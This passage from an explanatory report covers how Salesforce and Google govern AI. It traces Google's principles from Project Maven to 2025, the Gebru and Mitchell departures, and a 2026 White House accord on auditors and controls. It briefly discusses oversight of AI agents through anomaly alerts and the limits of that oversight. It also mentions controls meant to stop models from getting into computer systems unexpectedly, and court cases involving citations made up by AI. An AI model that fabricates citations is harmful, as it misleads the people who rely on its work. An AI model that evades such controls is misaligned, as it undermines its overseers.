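She gave CXOTalk the example of scheduling a medical appointment, which AI can easily do. Someone just diagnosed with a serious disease may need a person to make that first call, because it also begins a relationship. An accounting firm she mentioned uses AI to tell clients whether it has filed their tax returns, but passes questions about tax strategy to a human. That advice is regulated, and giving it also builds loyalty. Routine questions with known answers suit AI, then, while new situations, regulated advice and emotionally difficult moments should go to people.

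For the work that agents take on, Goldman prefers a "human at the helm" to the older "human in the loop". A person in the loop approves each output, such as an email that AI has drafted. She thinks such approval is impractical for an agent that works through 50,000 pieces of data, since checking each one would defeat the purpose of using the agent. A person at the helm sets the goal and limits in advance, receives alerts about anomalies, and remains accountable for the result.

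The weakness is that somebody has to decide in advance what counts as an anomaly, so an error nobody foresaw may trigger no alert. Goldman herself says people trust AI too much, and points to well over 1,000 court cases involving citations that AI made up. The lawyers in those cases had only a few documents to check and still missed the errors, so a manager supervising thousands of actions could easily do worse. She recommends starting agents on a narrow range of tasks, as one would with a junior employee, and building in pauses for people to think about a problem before asking AI.

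Salesforce's AI policy still requires a person to make any final decision with legal effects. That exception makes Goldman's approach more persuasive.

### Goldman and Benioff on regulation

Goldman wants society to set basic rules and companies to experiment within them. Some of these rules already exist, she told CXOTalk, because discrimination is illegal whether or not a company uses AI. Others are new, such as requiring companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. This is close to IBM's precision regulation. Asked about AI taking over, she said nobody knows how fast the technology will progress, and that buyers should insist on systems they can monitor.

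Benioff puts more weight on liability. In January 2026 he told CNBC at Davos that AI needed more regulation, and criticised Section 230, the US law that protects online companies from many lawsuits over what their users post. By September he was more guarded. Herrera (2026) reported in *Salesforce's Marc Benioff to AI industry* that he dismissed fears that AI could wipe out humanity and would not say whether governments should regulate AI companies. But he said that companies should answer for their products "before people are hurt", and that product liability law could hold them to account, as it does carmakers.

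His case for self-regulation is that only the companies know what is happening in their laboratories. That is an equally good reason to let outsiders in, as Smith at Microsoft has proposed. Liability law usually applies after an injury, so it prevents harm only if companies expect to lose in court. With AI agents, it is often uncertain who would lose, because Salesforce supplies the platform, another company may supply the model, and the customer writes the agent's instructions. Salesforce's policy also makes the customer responsible for deciding whether the agent's use is safe.

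## Google's AI Principles and the people responsible for them

Google has never put one executive in charge of responsible AI, as Microsoft and Salesforce have. In 2018 it set up a team to check products and contracts against its new AI Principles, while separate researchers studied and published papers on the harms AI could do. Marian Croak, an engineer, took charge of the research side in February 2021. She still had that title in August 2026, but Google has moved many of the people who do the work.

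### Project Maven and the 2018 principles

Google wrote its principles after a dispute over military work. In September 2017 it signed a contract that let the US Defense Department use its AI to analyse drone footage for Project Maven. The following April, thousands of employees signed a petition asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the project and renounce such work. Some resigned, several according to an Associated Press report in The Washington Times (2018) and dozens according to Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

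Six days later Google published its principles and called them "concrete standards". It listed seven objectives: AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be available only for uses that fit the other principles. It also named four kinds of application that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, although where there was a material risk Google would proceed if the benefits substantially outweighed it;
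- weapons, and anything else designed or used mainly to injure people or to help directly in injuring them;
- tools that collect or use data for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms";
- anything with a purpose that conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

The weapons clause was the firmest of these, because the first clause included an exception and the third depended on norms that Google did not define. Even the weapons clause might not have ruled out Maven, since software that sorts drone footage contributes to injury only indirectly. Google added that it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, recruitment, and search and rescue.

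### How Google reviewed products and deals

By December 2018 Google had three levels of review. A Responsible Innovation team, which Jen Gennai founded and led, made the first assessment. Senior experts from across the company advised on technical questions, and a council of senior executives took the hardest cases and those affecting several products. Google's *The AI Principles Review Process* compares the method to case law. Reviewers weigh a technology's likely benefits and harms, look at how they decided similar cases, and then approve the project, reject it or ask for changes. Their decision can become a precedent for later cases.

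The reviewers handled more than 100 cases in the first six months, and most went ahead. Research on reading speech from video of people's faces continued after the team explained more clearly how it could help disabled people and what the models could not do. Google held back a general-purpose facial recognition service for outside developers until it had worked through "important technology and policy questions". Two years later, IBM gave up a similar product that it had been selling.

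Google Cloud had two committees of its own, known as Iced Tea and Lemonaid. Lemonaid reviewed custom systems for individual customers. Its best-documented case began in September 2020, when a financial company wanted AI to judge people's creditworthiness. Google Cloud thought credit scoring could become a market worth billions of dollars a year, but in October the committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against the project, according to a Reuters report in Euronews' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021). Members feared that a system trained on past lending would repeat past discrimination. They also told the sales staff to turn down all creditworthiness deals until research on bias had improved.

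This refusal is clearer than any in Microsoft's published account of its Sensitive Use reviews, and it cost Google potential revenue. But the committee postponed this business and told sales staff that the company hoped to offer credit products one day. Fortune (2022) reported that Lemonaid also turned down a customer who wanted to measure callers' stress from their breathing and tone of voice. The executive council had by then stopped new services for reading emotions, partly because facial expressions mean different things in different cultures.

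All these accounts come from the companies' own ethics staff, who had good reason to describe their successes. The same Reuters report quoted Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, who doubted that such committees could realistically become transparent and independent.

### An outside council that lasted nine days

Google tried to bring in outsiders. On 26 March 2019 Kent Walker, who leads its legal and policy work, announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight people, which could advise Google but not overrule it. Its members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the former diplomat William Burns. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) explained that the council would meet four times that year to discuss hard cases such as facial recognition, and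 that Google would publish a summary.

Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew within a week. Thousands of employees called for Google to remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over views they described as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. Google ended the council on 4 April, saying it could not function as intended "in the current environment".

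Google could have replaced one or two members and kept the council. Instead, it promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions. Under its later review process, staff consult trusted external advisers "if necessary", so Google decides whom to ask and when.

### The departures of Gebru and Mitchell

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team, which did research and had no formal power over products. Gebru was known for work showing that facial recognition was less accurate for women and people with darker skin. In 2020 she and several colleagues inside and outside Google wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models. Google was already using one such model, BERT, in its search engine.

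MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes four risks of large language models raised in the draft paper. Training the models takes a lot of energy, and mainly rich organisations benefit. Developers collect too much text from the internet for anyone to check it properly for racist or sexist language. Work on ever larger models takes effort away from smaller ones trained on carefully chosen data. Because the models write so fluently, people can easily use them to mislead others.

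In November Megan Kacholia, a vice president at Google Research, told Gebru to retract the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, later explained the decision in an email to staff, which Platformer printed in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that Google required two weeks for internal review and that the team had shared the paper only a day before the conference deadline. He also thought the paper ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased.

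Gebru had described events differently in an email to colleagues. She said she had told the policy and publicity staff about the paper before writing it and had sent drafts to more than 30 researchers. Her managers then gave her the criticisms in a confidential document and would not tell her who had written it. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive information and never for the quality of the literature review. Emily Bender, a co-author at the University of Washington, pointed out that the conference would review the paper anyway.

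Dean's complaint about timing may be fair, but his complaint about missing research is a weak reason to withdraw a paper with 128 references, because the authors could have added more.

On 2 December Gebru announced that Google had dismissed her, but Google said she had resigned. She had told Kacholia that she would leave after a transition period unless Google addressed her concerns about the review, according to Fortune (2020). Google refused her conditions and accepted her resignation with immediate effect, saying her email to colleagues was inconsistent with what it expected of a manager.

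Both sides therefore agree that Gebru offered to leave under certain conditions. But by Dean's own account, she proposed to "work on an end date", and Google chose to end her employment immediately. That makes the outcome closer to a dismissal than Google's description suggests. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that more than 2,600 Google employees had signed a petition against it by 15 December.

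In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell out of her email. *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (Axios, 2021) cites a source who said she had been using automated scripts to search her messages for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (Axios, 2021) reports that Google dismissed her on 19 February and accused her of removing confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Nobody disputes that Mitchell was dismissed, whereas it is disputed whether Gebru was.

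That same day Google announced the end of its inquiry into Gebru's departure, without publishing the findings. Dean apologised for not handling her departure with more sensitivity. He promised a clearer process for approving research papers, HR checks on sensitive departures, and more than twice as many staff working on employee retention. Google would also tie senior executives' pay partly to diversity goals. A year later Alex Hanna, who had worked on the Ethical AI team, still called the review of papers "arbitrary", and Google declined to say whether it had changed the process.

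### Marian Croak's appointment

Google announced Croak's appointment on 18 February 2021, the day before it dismissed Mitchell. Croak had more than 200 patents, many of them for carrying phone calls over the internet. She joined Google in 2014 after a career at AT&T, and worked on the reliability of its services and on bringing public Wi-Fi to Indian railway stations. Her doctorate was in social psychology and quantitative analysis, and her dissertation dealt with altruistic behaviour and bias between groups.

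She took over ten teams working on ethics, fairness and accessibility, including Ethical AI, and reported to Dean, according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ. Grant and Bass (2021) reported in *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* that Kacholia no longer oversaw these researchers.

Croak wanted researchers and engineers to turn abstract principles into practical tools. In the interview *Marian Croak's vision for responsible AI at Google* (Hejazi Moghadam, 2021), she said that people in the field could not agree on whose definition of fairness or safety to use, and she hoped for a "more diplomatic" conversation. She compared the task to developing internet calling, which had required fast-moving internet specialists to cooperate with more methodical engineers.

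Diplomacy was sensible advice for running a divided department, but it would not settle whether managers could stop a critical paper, which was the issue in the dispute with Gebru. Hanna called Croak's appointment "a betrayal" because Google had arranged it without the team's knowledge, according to The Business Standard's *Google names exec to oversee responsible AI research after staff unrest*. Axios noted that none of Croak's earlier work dealt directly with AI ethics.

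In May 2021 Croak announced plans to double her research staff to 200. She said ethical lapses would severely damage the brand. She gave the example of an app that detects irregular heart rhythms through a phone's camera. Her team had helped find that it made more errors for people with darker skin, and the developers had to deal with this before release (Kanebridge News, *Google Plans To Double AI Ethics Research Staff*, reprinted from the Wall Street Journal).

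A year later, former employees told Tech Brew that they had seen little of the promised growth (*One year after promising to double AI ethics team, Google is light*, 2022). Croak replied that the teams were still growing, but Google gave no figures. Tulsee Doshi, the organisation's head of product, said that bringing the teams together had given them clearer goals and more attention from senior leaders.

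Blake Lemoine, an engineer in the division who soon afterwards became known for claiming that a Google chatbot was sentient, thought the company was heading in the right direction. But he said that product teams were "in no way, shape, or form" required to get ethics reviews from Croak's researchers. Some teams, such as YouTube's, asked for help. The others would work with her researchers only if they thought ethics would improve the product. Gennai's team, which did not report to Croak, handled the formal reviews.

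### Who does the work now

Google broke up Gennai's team in early 2024. In January, Wired reported that she had left her role and that most of her staff were moving to Trust and Safety, the department that deals with abuse of Google's services. The team had completed more than 500 reviews in 2023, including one of the chatbot Bard.

In April 2024 Pichai told employees that the responsible AI teams in Google Research would move to Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, to be closer to where it builds its models. Other responsibility teams would join Trust and Safety. The move to DeepMind should help researchers influence a model early, but it also put them under executives whose main job is to produce better models.

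Google DeepMind already had two review bodies. Its Responsibility and Safety Council, which Helen King and chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim chaired in 2024, assesses projects against the AI Principles. An AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from very capable AI.

TIME's *Marian Croak* (27 August 2026) lists Croak as vice president of responsible AI and human-centered technology. NCWIT's undated biography, *Marian Rogers Croak*, gives her title as vice president of human-centered AI and foundational machine learning. The TIME profile is better evidence because it is dated, so she probably still holds the post it lists. It is unclear how many of her original ten teams still report to her.

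The TIME profile is mostly about measurement. Croak wants developers to compare models by how users feel about them, how well the models understand different cultures and whether they bring lasting value. Google already uses her research on these measures in its models.

She did not sign the company's latest annual report on responsible AI. Laurie Richardson, vice president of Trust and Safety, and King, vice president of responsibility at Google DeepMind, introduced it in February 2026 (Richardson and King, 2026, *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*). These two now appear to be responsible for most of the work that Crampton's office does at Microsoft.

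### What Google removed in 2025

On 4 February 2025, Google replaced the 2018 principles with a shorter text under three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Google also dropped the list of applications that it would not pursue.

| 2018 exclusion | 2025 text |
|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm | Google will develop AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks |
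| Weapons and technologies that directly facilitate injury | No equivalent |
| Surveillance violating internationally accepted norms | No equivalent |
| Technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | Human oversight and due diligence to align with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" |

The change on harm is small, because the old clause already allowed Google to weigh benefits against risks. Reviewers are affected much more by the change on weapons. In 2018 they could reject a weapon by pointing to the clause, but now they have to argue that its risks are too high or that it would break international law. This is harder because many weapons are lawful and the governments that buy them believe the benefits are considerable.

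Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, defended the new text in a blog post. They cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. They wrote that companies and governments that shared democratic values should build AI that, among other things, "supports national security". Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's AI research group, welcomed the change because he thought American companies should help their country's armed forces. Mitchell told Bloomberg that the change erased the work of many people at Google, and that the company would probably now work on technology that can kill.

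The case for helping a democratic government defend itself is serious, but it does not explain why Google also dropped the surveillance clause, which covered only surveillance that violated international norms. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The contracts do not mean that Google is building weapons, since the 2018 principles also allowed a lot of military work.

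### Pichai and Walker on regulation

Croak has mostly left others to discuss regulation. She told TIME that she wanted her way of comparing models to become an industry standard, which companies could adopt without a law requiring it.

Pichai wrote in the Financial Times in January 2020 that there was "no question" that AI needed regulation. He wanted rules proportionate to the risk, starting from existing law and adding new rules for products such as self-driving cars. In May 2023 he wrote in the same newspaper that AI was too important not to regulate, and "too important not to regulate well".

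In comments to the US Commerce Department that June, Google explained what it meant by regulating well. It wanted existing regulators to supervise AI in their own fields, with advice from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and opposed a new "Department of AI". This position was much closer to IBM's precision regulation than to the licensing agency Smith had proposed on Microsoft's behalf a few weeks earlier.

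By 2025 Google was putting more effort into limiting AI regulation. In March it asked the White House to support federal preemption of state laws on the most capable models. In November Pichai told Fox News that state legislatures were considering more than 1,000 AI bills, and asked how American companies could compete with China under so many different rules. A single national law would be simpler to follow, but whether it protected people as well as state laws would depend on its contents. Preemption without a strong federal law would mostly remove protections.

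Walker took a similar position on Europe's code of practice, a voluntary document that makers of general-purpose models can use to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. In February 2025 he called a draft "a step in the wrong direction". On 30 July he announced that Google would sign the final version, although he still worried that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe, expose trade secrets and depart from EU copyright law. Meta refused to sign. Google was willing to accept outside rules it disliked, though the Act would have applied to it whether or not it signed.

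### Auditors by the end of December

Of the four companies, only Google met the White House's AI task force on 3 December 2026, along with Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. All six agreed that by 31 December they would form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of their models, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the same date they must announce how they will introduce controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company also aims to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by then.

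Google already has several internal teams that could do this work. The auditor would be the first outside body with a continuing role in checking its AI since the 2019 council collapsed. But each company hires its own auditor, and the accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) noted, quoting Semafor. The accord may still have some force because the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission co-leads the task force (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The commission can act against companies that mislead the public, which could include a company that announces an audit and does not carry it out.
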